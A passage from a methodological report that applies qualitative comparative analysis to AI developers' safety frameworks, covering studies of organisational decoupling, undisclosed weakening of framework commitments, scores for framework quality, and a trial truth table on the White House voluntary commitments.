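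Bromley and colleagues considered eight conditions, including the leader's reasons for planning, whether staff and others took part, the organisation's age, and whether it had a new leader or had suffered in the economic downturn. They began with fuzzy scores, but the results changed with the cut-offs, so they recorded each condition as present or absent instead.

About nine in ten leaders gave what the researchers call an opportunistic reason for planning, usually a funder's requirement or some other pressing need, whether or not planning became routine in their organisation. Internal conditions differed more between the two groups. Staff or other affected people took part in 90% of the organisations where planning became routine, compared with 67% of those where it did not. Of the 12 leaders who saw planning as a normal part of management, 11 made it routine.

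The researchers concluded that this managerial attitude was not enough by itself, but that it led to routine planning in organisations that were also older than average or had felt the downturn. Of the 12 organisations with such a leader, ten were older or had felt the downturn, and all ten made planning routine. One of the other two also did and one did not, so the conclusion that the attitude was not enough by itself rests on a single case. The published routes together account for only 35% of the organisations where planning became routine.

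The evidence for a combination is better among the plans that were left idle. In the published truth table, all five organisations with a new leader and little participation ended up with an idle plan. So did 7 of the 22 with a new leader and broad participation, and 3 of the 10 with an established leader and little participation. Neither condition had much effect alone, though five organisations is a very small sample.

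The obvious parallel would be a safety framework written by a small policy team under a new chief executive. A researcher could find out who helped write each developer's framework, and this might predict more than the developer's stated reasons for publishing it.

### Factories that adopted the same standard

Misangyi (2016), in *Institutional complexity and the meaning of loose coupling*, used QCA to see which practices went with which stated reasons for adopting a standard. The cases were 28 American business facilities, mostly factories and power plants, that had all set up an environmental management system around 1999 or 2000. Such a system is supposed to include seven practices: consulting outsiders, rewarding managers, rewarding other staff, two kinds of training, regular audits, and review by senior management. Only one facility carried out all seven, and three carried out none.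 The facilities had volunteered for the project and received help with the standard, so ignorance is unlikely to explain what they left out.

Most facilities gave more than one reason. Twenty-six cited protecting the environment, 23 cited complying with regulations, and 15 cited public relations or competitive advantage. Misangyi found that combinations of rewards and training were associated with the environmental reason (consistency 0.95, coverage 0.79). The high consistency is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because nearly every facility gave that reason whether or not it used those combinations.

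Four combinations went with public relations as a reason, with a consistency of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.70. Misangyi considered the absence of rewards for managers the key to them, but managers did receive rewards in one of the four. A simple count doesn't support this interpretation either, since public relations was a reason at 7 of the 12 facilities that rewarded managers and at 8 of the 16 that did not. We can infer almost nothing about a facility's motives from missing rewards until we know what else it did. Someone who thinks conditions work in combination would expect this, but it also makes missing rewards a poor warning sign by themselves.

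In Misangyi's study, seven facilities were scored as having consulted outsiders about their goals. Misangyi went back to the records and found that five of them had only talked to government officials, while two had a formal group of outside representatives. Scoring AI developers carries a similar risk, because "external review" of a model could mean anything from a short conversation to months of access.

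All 28 facilities had adopted the system, so the study can't explain why others did not. It would be more useful for comparing developers that already have frameworks.

### How states govern AI

In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) used QCA to study why some countries leave much of AI governance to local authorities, companies and researchers while others concentrate it in central government. They compared the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia on three conditions: income per person, capacity for AI research and development, and the level of ethical risk.

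The route to decentralised governance was high income with strong research capacity, with a consistency of 0.86 and a coverage of 0.77. The two routes to centralised governance combined weak research capacity with either high income or high ethical risk. Together, these two routes had a consistency and a coverage of 0.86.

High income adds nothing to the decentralised route. A case's membership in a combination is its lowest score on any of the conditions, and all eight states score lower on research capacity than on income. Combining the two therefore gives the same scores as research capacity alone. Sun and Chen's parsimonious solution drops income and has the same fit.

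The route is also unstable. When Sun and Chen raised the consistency cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85, high ethical risk became part of the route and its coverage fell to 0.53. This happened because of Germany and Singapore, which are both rich states with low measured risk and similar scores for research capacity (0.54 and 0.52), but very different scores for decentralisation (0.69 and 0.18).

Another problem is how the study measures its outcome, decentralisation. China scores highest of the eight countries, at 0.97, ahead of the United States at 0.88. The measure includes counts of local AI policies, open models and developer communities, and a country with a huge AI industry will have many of all three. The same industry also produces patents, AI systems and supercomputers, which the study includes in its measure of research capacity. Part of the result may therefore reflect only the size of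 each country's AI industry.

For these reasons, the study does little to explain developers' conduct, though it illustrates the problem with using conditions that overlap with the outcome they are meant to explain.

### Regression and QCA on the same companies

Supporters of QCA say that it finds patterns that regression misses. Sociologists studying the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s applied both methods to the same companies, which allows a direct comparison. They wanted to know why activists targeted Nike and Gap but not other companies with similar factories. They used 1,467 trade-journal articles and other sources to record which of 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies faced campaigns between 1993 and 2000, and found that about a quarter did.

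In the regression, larger companies and companies that had been targets before were more likely to become targets. Heavy advertisers and companies with a good reputation in the business world each had more than twice the odds of other companies. The regression was also evidence against some popular explanations. Moving production abroad did not attract campaigns in general, and there was no sign that unions were steering activists towards companies that had moved jobs overseas. Being known for social responsibility had no clear effect.

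The researchers also tested whether size mattered more for companies with strong brands or good reputations, and found no significant interaction. They then ran a QCA on the 120 companies with enough data. A large company with a strong brand, a good reputation, a charitable foundation and a place in an index of responsible companies was almost certain to be a major target (consistency 0.93). The most common route to becoming one required all of these conditions except the foundation.

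One of the routes to not being targeted was almost the same, except that its large, well-regarded companies in the responsibility index did not have heavy branding. Among such companies, branding seems to have made the difference between being a major target and not being targeted at all. The regression could not isolate this group because it averaged over all kinds of company and tested interactions between only two features at a time. However, the route was rare, and the researchers accepted configurations with a consistency as low as 0.65 as routes to being a target, well below the usual recommended minimum.

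Finally, they added the main QCA combinations to the regression. Companies with the most common combination still had much higher odds of becoming targets after controls for company type, period and earlier campaigns. This was a sensible check, although it used the same data that had produced the combinations. Regression was better at separating overlapping explanations and taking account of time, while QCA was better at picking out a particular kind of company for closer study.

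The results also complicate Marx's finding about the Fair Labor Association. Companies faced campaign pressure partly because of their characteristics, so pressure may be a proxy for size and fame. The same could be true of AI. OpenAI and Google attract lawsuits and press attention partly because so many people use their products, so a study that found more safety work at developers under pressure would need to check whether size and fame explained the result.

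### Combinations against single conditions

The table compares the published routes with one condition from the same study. Each pair of numbers gives consistency, then coverage. The single-condition figures come from the published data, and Sun and Chen report theirs directly.

| Study | Outcome | All published routes | One condition alone | Its scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halme and colleagues | Environmental improvement | 0.87, 0.81 | Strong CSR department | 0.74, 0.96 |
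| Halme and colleagues | Social improvement | 0.71, 0.81 | Integration into core business | 0.67, 0.89 |
| Bromley and colleagues | Planning became routine | 1.00, 0.35 | Managerial attitude | 0.92, 0.22 |
| Bromley and colleagues | Plan left idle | 0.92, 0.46 | Others left out of planning | 0.53, 0.33 |
| Misangyi | Public relations reason | 1.00, 0.70 | No rewards for managers | 0.62, 0.79 |
| Sun and Chen | Decentralised governance | 0.86, 0.77 | Strong research capacity | 0.86, 0.77 |
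| Sun and Chen | Centralised governance | 0.86, 0.86 | Weak research capacity | 0.82, 0.89 |

Combinations do much better than single conditions in two rows, those for idle plans and for the public relations reason. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen's study of 17 multinationals is similar, since none of its four conditions came close to being necessary. In the other rows, one condition accounts for most of the result. A strong CSR department passes the usual 0.9 test for a necessary condition of environmental improvement. Eight of the 11 companies with such a department improved, compared with one of the eight without.

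Some advantage for the combinations should be expected anyway, because the software searches for the ones that fit best. A study of AI developers should therefore report how well its best single condition fits, and readers should be sceptical of a combination that fits only slightly better than one of the conditions in it.

### What recurs across the studies

Outside pressure appears in nearly all the studies of organisations, but it seems to explain which ones take part better than which ones follow through. Shoe companies joined the Fair Labor Association only under pressure. Charities wrote plans because funders wanted them, but those that ignored their plans had faced much the same demands as those that used them. Most of the European companies faced environmental pressure, but many of those did not improve.

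What happened afterwards depended more on conditions inside the organisation: whether a department was responsible for the practice, whether staff took part, and whether managers thought the practice was worth having. Crilly and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the companies they studied had similar policies but differed in how managers saw them.

Applied to AI, this would mean that summits and laws determine when developers publish frameworks, and that internal arrangements determine what the frameworks change. The record since 2023 is compatible with this. A cluster of companies published around the Paris deadline, and the AI Safety Index then found wide differences in governance among developers that had published. However, this is a loose analogy from other industries.

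### Why the findings may not transfer

There are far fewer AI developers to study. The sweatshop study covered 151 companies and Bromley and colleagues studied 200 charities, while only 20 companies had made the Seoul commitments by early 2025. AI developers also watch each other closely, so the four that weakened their pause pledges may not be four independent pieces of evidence.

AI also changes much faster. Halme and colleagues compared results three years apart because responsible practices take time to have an effect. A three-year comparison ending in December 2026 would start when the first safety framework was about three months old. Anthropic published a pledge to pause and withdrew it less than two and a half years later. A condition such as "strong competition" or "government pressure" could reverse between the start of a study and its publication.

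The factories that Misangyi studied had all adopted a system with the same expected practices, so it was clear which ones each factory had left out. AI developers mostly wrote their own frameworks, which contain different commitments. The EU's Code of Practice provides a more uniform list of practices, but only for the companies that signed its safety chapter.

The hardest difference to get around is in how visible the harms are. Activists could visit a shoe factory, talk to its workers and publish what they saw. Companies count injuries and tonnes of carbon dioxide every year, so a researcher can tell whether the numbers fell after a policy was introduced. Some harms from AI are also visible, such as abusive images or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But safety frameworks are mainly about disasters that are rare or have never happened. A developer whose safeguards had stopped someone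 from making a biological weapon might have the same public record as one with weak safeguards whose models nobody had tried to misuse.

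## Whether a published policy counts as adoption

A company can publish a safety policy and ignore it, or run every test in it and release the model whatever the results. The conditions that lead companies to publish may therefore differ from those that lead them to test, or to hold back a model that does badly. Publication is easier to study, because anyone can check whether a developer has published a policy, but outsiders seldom find out whether its safeguards have prevented anything.

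### Publication, practice and influence

A developer could count as having adopted a safety practice if it has published a policy, if it carries out the practice, or if the results can change a decision to release a model. The table lists public evidence a researcher could look for.

| Practice | Policy published | Practice carried out | Results can change a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A promise to have models attacked or probed | A report of who tested which model and what they found | Added safeguards, a delay or a cancelled release after a bad result |
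| Staged release | A rule for when access will widen | Dated announcements of who got access | A stage that the developer delayed or cancelled because of problems in an earlier one |
| Safety framework | The framework and its past versions | Test results and risk assessments for each major model | A person or body with the power to stop a release, ideally one that has used it |

For red-teaming, a promise is weak evidence of adoption because the developer can withdraw it. In February 2025 xAI promised in its framework to have outside red teams test its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that by August xAI said only that it "may" show outside red teams unredacted versions of what it publishes. Anthropic's account of its biology and chemistry tests on Claude Opus 4.7 is better evidence because it covers who did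 the testing, what they found and which protections Anthropic chose as a result.

Staged release is easy to observe but hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, each with a larger model, so we can't tell from the record whether it would have stopped if it had found problems. A rule written in advance, stating what would halt the rollout, would be more informative than the release dates.

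A developer can publish a safety framework without following all of it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on how a model performed in tests. A developer can also use a safety practice without a written policy. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, before it had a framework, but Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether to give it credit because the work might have been a one-off experiment.

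Influence on releases is the hardest to establish. When a test finds nothing dangerous, the release goes ahead, which doesn't show what the developer would have done about a bad result. Researchers therefore have to rely partly on who has the power to stop a release. According to Stelling and colleagues, ten of the twelve published frameworks explain reasonably well how the company decides whether to go ahead, but only three give a role to the board or one of its committees. Outside checks are also scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to how new most frameworks are, how little information companies publish and the lack of standardised external audits.

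### Why policies and conduct come apart

The classic explanation for gaps between an organisation's formal rules and its daily work is decoupling. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations create departments, programmes and rules partly because governments, courts and the public expect them to. Having the expected structure makes a company look responsible, whether or not the structure works. But general rules often fit badly with daily work, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore keep the rules, let staff work informally and avoid checking closely.

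An organisation's practice can differ from its published policy without anyone lying. Managers and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan thought the gap might even serve an organisation well in the long run. They expected it mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools and hospitals, and the results of safety frameworks are extremely hard to judge.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a rival account, based on the *Challenger* disaster. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes searching NASA's records for misconduct she expected to find, and discovering that the alleged rule violations had followed NASA's own rules. For example, investigators had been angry that a manager "waived" a launch restriction, but a waiver was a formal document that NASA issued only after an extra safety review.

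Vaughan concluded that the organisation's structure had hidden the danger, and called this "structural secrecy". At the lowest level of review, engineers spent a day arguing over thick files of charts, but the top level got two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data were left out. Safety inspectors learned of a problem only if engineers had already classified it as serious. Everyone knew about the damaged seals, but few could see the combined effect of the separate decisions to accept the damage.

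If AI developers are decoupling their policies from their conduct, we would expect their frameworks to look alike while their conduct varies. We would also expect them to set vague goals, resist inspection, and say less about changes that make them look bad. Structural secrecy would also produce gaps between policy and conduct, but in places where information gets lost between teams, and there is no obvious reason for those gaps to favour the company. Better internal reporting would help a company whose leaders don't know what its teams are doing, but it would do little for one that benefits from not checking.

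A company can also do everything its policy requires and achieve little. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* calls this a gap between means and ends, and argues that as organisations come under pressure to do what they say, it has become more common than the gap between policy and practice. A developer would have this problem if it ran all the tests its policy required but the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, and a study that measured only whether the tests took place would miss it.

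### Changes that developers did not announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how developers treat their own promises. Zhu collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from all twelve developers that had published one. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked each change against the developer's account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

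A commitment was any statement that the developer would do something, from "must" to "may". A change was "material" if it altered the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result. Rewording with the same force did not count. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The change was partly announced if the account mentioned the right group of commitments but not the direction or substance, and silent otherwise.

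Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of some kind, and contained 392 material changes:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = silent / material changes = 118 / 392 = 30%

The table adds up Zhu's figures for each developer. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document.

| Developer | Revisions | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient |
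|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Anthropic's row leaves out five revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit, so its overall record is better than the table suggests. But it published no such copy for its largest revision, version 3.0. In its long explanation of that revision, Anthropic did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

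Small edits to a policy can matter a lot. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the next version, whose thresholds the announcement described as "sharpened", Google DeepMind removed the number and replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates".

Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, moved elsewhere or disappeared. If the 173 new commitments are included, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage shows whether a framework became weaker overall, because each commitment counts equally, whether it concerns a pause in development or the date of a report. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, but excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

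### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, which led to one correction. The same model coded the full set three more times, and Zhu re-examined every commitment where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model then coded those commitments without seeing the earlier answers.

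Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, but only about 0.6 on how fully the developer had announced it. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Most of that disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. This affects the strict rate, which was 58% in the sample under Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% under the other two models' codes. The lenient rate depends on the distinction between partly announced and silent changes, and Zhu's re-examination moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. Both rates are therefore approximate, but only very large errors would bring the strict rate close to zero.

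Zhu, who wrote the codebook and knew the hypothesis, was the only person who coded the documents. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The results would be considerably more convincing if independent human coders coded even the 50-item sample.

### Decoupling or lost information?

Under the strict standard, 70% of weakened commitments went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu argues that this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, because a company that simply lost track of its edits should miss strengthening and weakening edits equally often. The partly announced changes fit structural secrecy better, since people who write summaries tend to think in themes and may not notice every commitment that changed.

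The difference between strengthened and weakened commitments is suggestive, but only 54 commitments were strengthened, and changes in the same revision are not independent. Zhu does not infer an intention to hide anything, because the staff who write these accounts may just be keen on the new measures. The evidence also comes only from documents, so it can show that a company says less about loosening its rules than about tightening them, but not whether it follows the rules that remain.

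New laws may not do much to make companies identify what they changed. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but a company can justify a revision without listing the commitments it changed. Under the strict standard, companies did not identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law.

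### How much the twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues graded the text of all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked the scores for consistency. The four areas in the table count equally towards the overall score.

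| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
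| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. But a company that matched the best existing policy on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from practices that at least one competitor has already promised to adopt.

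The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here but much lower in the AI Safety Index, which also considers research and test reports. G42 ranks third. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them. G42's score warrants particular caution because SaferAI, which did the assessment, had helped write G42's framework.

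These results support some of what Meyer and Rowan would expect. Goals are vague, with every company scoring below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Seven of the twelve score 0% on internal audits, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But the frameworks are less alike than the theory suggests, since the best score is four times the worst. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators much deeper access, which companies trying to avoid inspection probably wouldn't do.

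### What OpenAI's framework permits

A detailed policy can leave the final decision open, as a close reading of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the version that OpenAI published in April 2025. They checked whether each provision demands an action, leaving the company no way to avoid it, or only requests, encourages or allows it.

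One analysis found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for, but does not require, systematic tests for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system. The framework allows this only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

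The finding that the framework requires nothing rests partly on the argument that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no published policy could require anything, so the finding is less striking than it sounds. A more serious weakness of the framework is that the chief executive can overrule safety advice.

The board is one formal check on that power because it can reverse the chief executive's decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a score of 90% for this. Coggins and colleagues doubted the board's independence because Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped lead its safety committee. But they relied on an announcement from May 2024, and Altman left the committee that September.

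OpenAI also went beyond its policy. Coggins and colleagues note that it tested its o3 and o4-mini models for deception, bias and susceptibility to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), although its framework did not prioritize these. Researchers who relied on the framework alone would have missed those tests.

### Why developers want room to change the rules

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They are writing rules for abilities no model has yet, using tests that may stop being informative within a year. A threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may turn out to restrict harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Cohere left the danger of AI acting autonomously out of its framework because it considered the research too immature. Companies would also probably make fewer promises if they could never retract them.

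Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. A company may weaken a sentence to correct an earlier mistake, or simplify its public documents while tightening its internal procedures. They contrast xAI's unexplained changes with Anthropic's version 3.0, which Anthropic publicly explained at length.

The need for flexibility explains why companies change their rules, but not why they leave changes out of their own accounts. A marked-up copy takes almost no effort to produce. Zhu traced one small Anthropic revision that came with such a copy. The copy showed all five material changes, but the written summaries did not identify two of them. The timing of a revision can also raise doubts. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. The version that xAI published a month later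 had no such thresholds. xAI may have had a technical reason for removing them, but it published no account of the revision.

### Scoring adoption from 0 to 1

A QCA of developers would have to calibrate the outcome, "has adopted a safety framework". The following rule is only an illustration:

- **0:** The developer has no published framework.
- **0.33:** It has published one, but there is no public evidence that it ran the promised tests on its latest major model.
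- **0.67:** It has published one and reported at least some of those tests.
- **1:** It has also changed how, when or whether it released a model because of a result.

By convention, a score above 0.5 puts a developer in the set. A stricter rule could give scores above 0.5 only to developers whose test results have changed a release, and 0.33 to those that have only published a framework and reported tests. The table applies both rules to three developers, using evidence up to summer 2026.

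| Developer | Published | Carried out | Changed a release | First rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | Yes | In part | No evidence | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | No | No evidence | No evidence | 0 | 0 |

Meta scores 1 because of the safeguards it added to Muse Spark after testing it for chemical and biological dangers. This is Meta's own account, and the company might have planned those safeguards anyway. xAI has reported some tests, but it has no known procedure for stopping a release because of the results. Under the first rule, xAI would have scored only 0.33 in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

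xAI is an adopter under the first rule but not under the stricter one, and this changes what a study has to explain. Under the first rule, Meta and xAI are adopters and Mistral is not, so American ownership fits perfectly. Under the stricter rule it no longer does, because Meta and xAI are both American. They also both signed the Seoul commitments, so a researcher would have to look for differences inside the two companies.

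A researcher could instead judge the text of the policies more strictly. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues used for each criterion, 10% means "barely acknowledged", 25% "partially addressed" and 50% "moderately addressed". If we apply this scale to the overall scores and use these percentages as the lower threshold, crossover and upper threshold in Ragin's formula, Anthropic's membership is 0.75 and OpenAI's is 0.72. G42's is 0.45, and an overall score two percentage points higher would have made it an adopter. Meta, which scored 1 under both of the other rules, gets 0.31, although the assessment predates the 57 commitments Meta added in 2026. If the crossover were 50%, none of the twelve would count as having adopted a safety framework.

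## Whether there are enough AI developers to compare

Under a slightly stricter definition of adoption, a pattern that had fitted perfectly no longer did, because of xAI alone. One company can make this difference because there are so few to compare. METR lists twelve with a safety framework, and 20 made the Seoul commitments. The number needed depends on how many conditions a researcher wants to test and how much the companies differ.

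### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to red-team their models, protect them from theft and report publicly on their risks. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether all 16 companies had kept these commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside experts for red-teaming, and scored every company on each. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

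The 16 companies scored 52% on average, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

The detailed tables give slightly higher averages, 53% overall and 23% for model weights. Most of the difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The tables give it full marks on all three indicators for model weights, but the text lists it among the companies that scored zero, so its overall score is either 47% or 37%. These three scores, out of 480 in total, change the average for model weights by six percentage points.

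Some of the points are also easy to earn. Half the companies make no models that produce images or sound, and all of them got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound.

### A trial truth table

Wang and colleagues noticed that the six highest scores belong to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most advanced models. They also noticed that the July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, while the September signatories averaged 45%. But six of the seven July signatories are Forum members, so we can't tell from these averages whether membership or early signing matters.

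A truth table can separate them. The trial below uses two conditions, Forum membership at the end of 2024 and signing in July 2023. The outcome is a score of at least 60%, or at least 18 of the 30 indicators, using scores from the detailed table. The trial only illustrates the method and does not show why companies keep their promises.

| Forum member | Signed in July 2023 | Companies and scores | Scored at least 60% |
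|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 6 of 6 |
| No | Yes | Inflection 37% | 0 of 1 |
| No | No | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37%, Apple 13% | 0 of 9 |
| Yes | No | None | Unknown |

M stands for membership in the Forum and F for signing in the first round, with lowercase letters for their absence. Only one row shows the outcome, a score of at least 60%, so the complex solution is MF, companies that both joined the Forum and signed in the first round.

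The parsimonious solution depends on the last row, a logical remainder. If we assume that a Forum member that signed late would also have scored at least 60%, then MF and Mf both lead to the outcome. The date of signing then makes no difference to members, so the two rows reduce to M. We can't reduce the solution to F instead, because Inflection signed early and scored only 37%.

Both solutions have a consistency and a coverage of 1.00 because they pick out the same six companies. They differ only in how they classify a combination of conditions that no existing company has, so these data cannot be used to choose between them.

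Outside evidence favours the shorter answer. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help its members keep commitments like these, and there is no obvious reason that help would work only for companies that signed in July. Inflection, the only company that signed early without joining the Forum, scored below the September average.

A stricter school of QCA would still reject the shorter answer. Thomann and Maggetti (2017), in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, describe an "enhanced" procedure that forbids assuming that the outcome can occur without a necessary condition. All six high scorers signed early, so early signing passes the test for necessity, and the procedure rules out a high-scoring member that signed late. But early signing passes only because the last row is empty, so the procedure would be using the lack of cases in that row as evidence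 about how such cases would turn out. Cooper and Glaesser consider it unsafe to apply the procedure without thinking about such perverse effects.

The best way to settle the question would be to observe a developer in the empty row. If Nvidia joined the Forum and scored 65% in a new round, the complex solution would be too narrow. If it joined and stayed at 50% for several years, the parsimonious solution would fail and the complex one would still hold.

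### How much depends on one company or one cut-off

Forum members would still outscore the other companies if the scores gave no credit for membership. Seven companies earned the indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely because of Forum membership. Without that indicator and a related one on sharing information with other companies, Amazon and Meta, the lowest-scoring members, would each have 64%, compared with 54% for IBM, the highest-scoring non-member.

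The result holds up less well if we remove Inflection. The table would then have two empty rows, and "joined the Forum" and "signed early" would explain the scores equally well. Inflection is also an odd company to rely on, because Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the scoring ended. Thomann and Maggetti warn that QCA is sensitive to single cases like this, because a row with one company counts as much as a row with nine.

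The table also depends on the cut-off. Any value from 54% to 66% gives the same table. At 50%, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce would pass, and the row of companies with neither condition would contain both successes and failures. At 70%, Amazon and Meta would fail. We chose 60% after seeing where the gap in the scores was, which a real study should avoid.

IBM was only two indicators short of 60%. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so a different team could plausibly have scored IBM at 60% or higher. The perfect fit is therefore much less certain than the large gap between most members and most non-members.

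The table also does not show that the Forum causes companies to keep their promises. Its members include some of the richest companies in the world, and four of its members founded it in the same month as the first White House pledges. Money or an existing interest in safety could explain why companies joined the Forum, signed early and scored high.

### More conditions, more empty rows

Two conditions are too few to cover the explanations that the main theories offer, which include law, competition, developers' own beliefs and public pressure. But each added condition doubles the number of rows in the table, so *k* conditions make 2^*k* rows and five make 32.

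Five yes-or-no conditions give a table of 32 rows, one for each combination. Twenty developers would fill at most 20 rows and leave at least 12 empty, while 12 developers would leave at least 20 empty. A researcher could assume that developers in an empty row would adopt the safety practice or that they wouldn't, so 12 empty rows allow 2^12, or 4,096, different sets of assumptions. The trial table had one empty row, so it allowed two sets.

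Too many conditions also make a bad explanation look good. If every developer has its own row in the table, no two developers can share a configuration and differ in outcome, so the researcher never sees the contradictions that would show that something is missing. *Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (csQCA), Contradictions and Consistency Benchmarks for Model Specification* (Marx and Dusa, 2011) tests whether poorly chosen conditions produce contradictions, and proposes limits on the number of conditions for a given number of cases. Rihoux (2016) cites this paper and gives a simpler rule of thumb, which is to have at least three times as many cases as conditions, and preferably as many cases as rows.

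| Conditions | Rows in the table | Three cases per condition | One case per row | Rows that 20 developers must leave empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 15 | 32 | 12 |
| 6 | 64 | 18 | 64 | 44 |

Twenty developers would meet both standards with four conditions, but only the looser one with five or six. Twelve developers could support at most four conditions.

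Greckhamer, Misangyi and Fiss (2013), in *The Two QCAs*, say that small studies usually have 12 to 50 cases and four to eight conditions. With ten or fewer cases, they consider qualitative comparative analysis too weak to support a causal model unless the researcher also studies each case in depth. This would apply to a study of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. A review of public health research, *The use of Qualitative Comparative Analysis to address causality in complex systems*, says that studies of up to 50 cases become risky at six to eight conditions.

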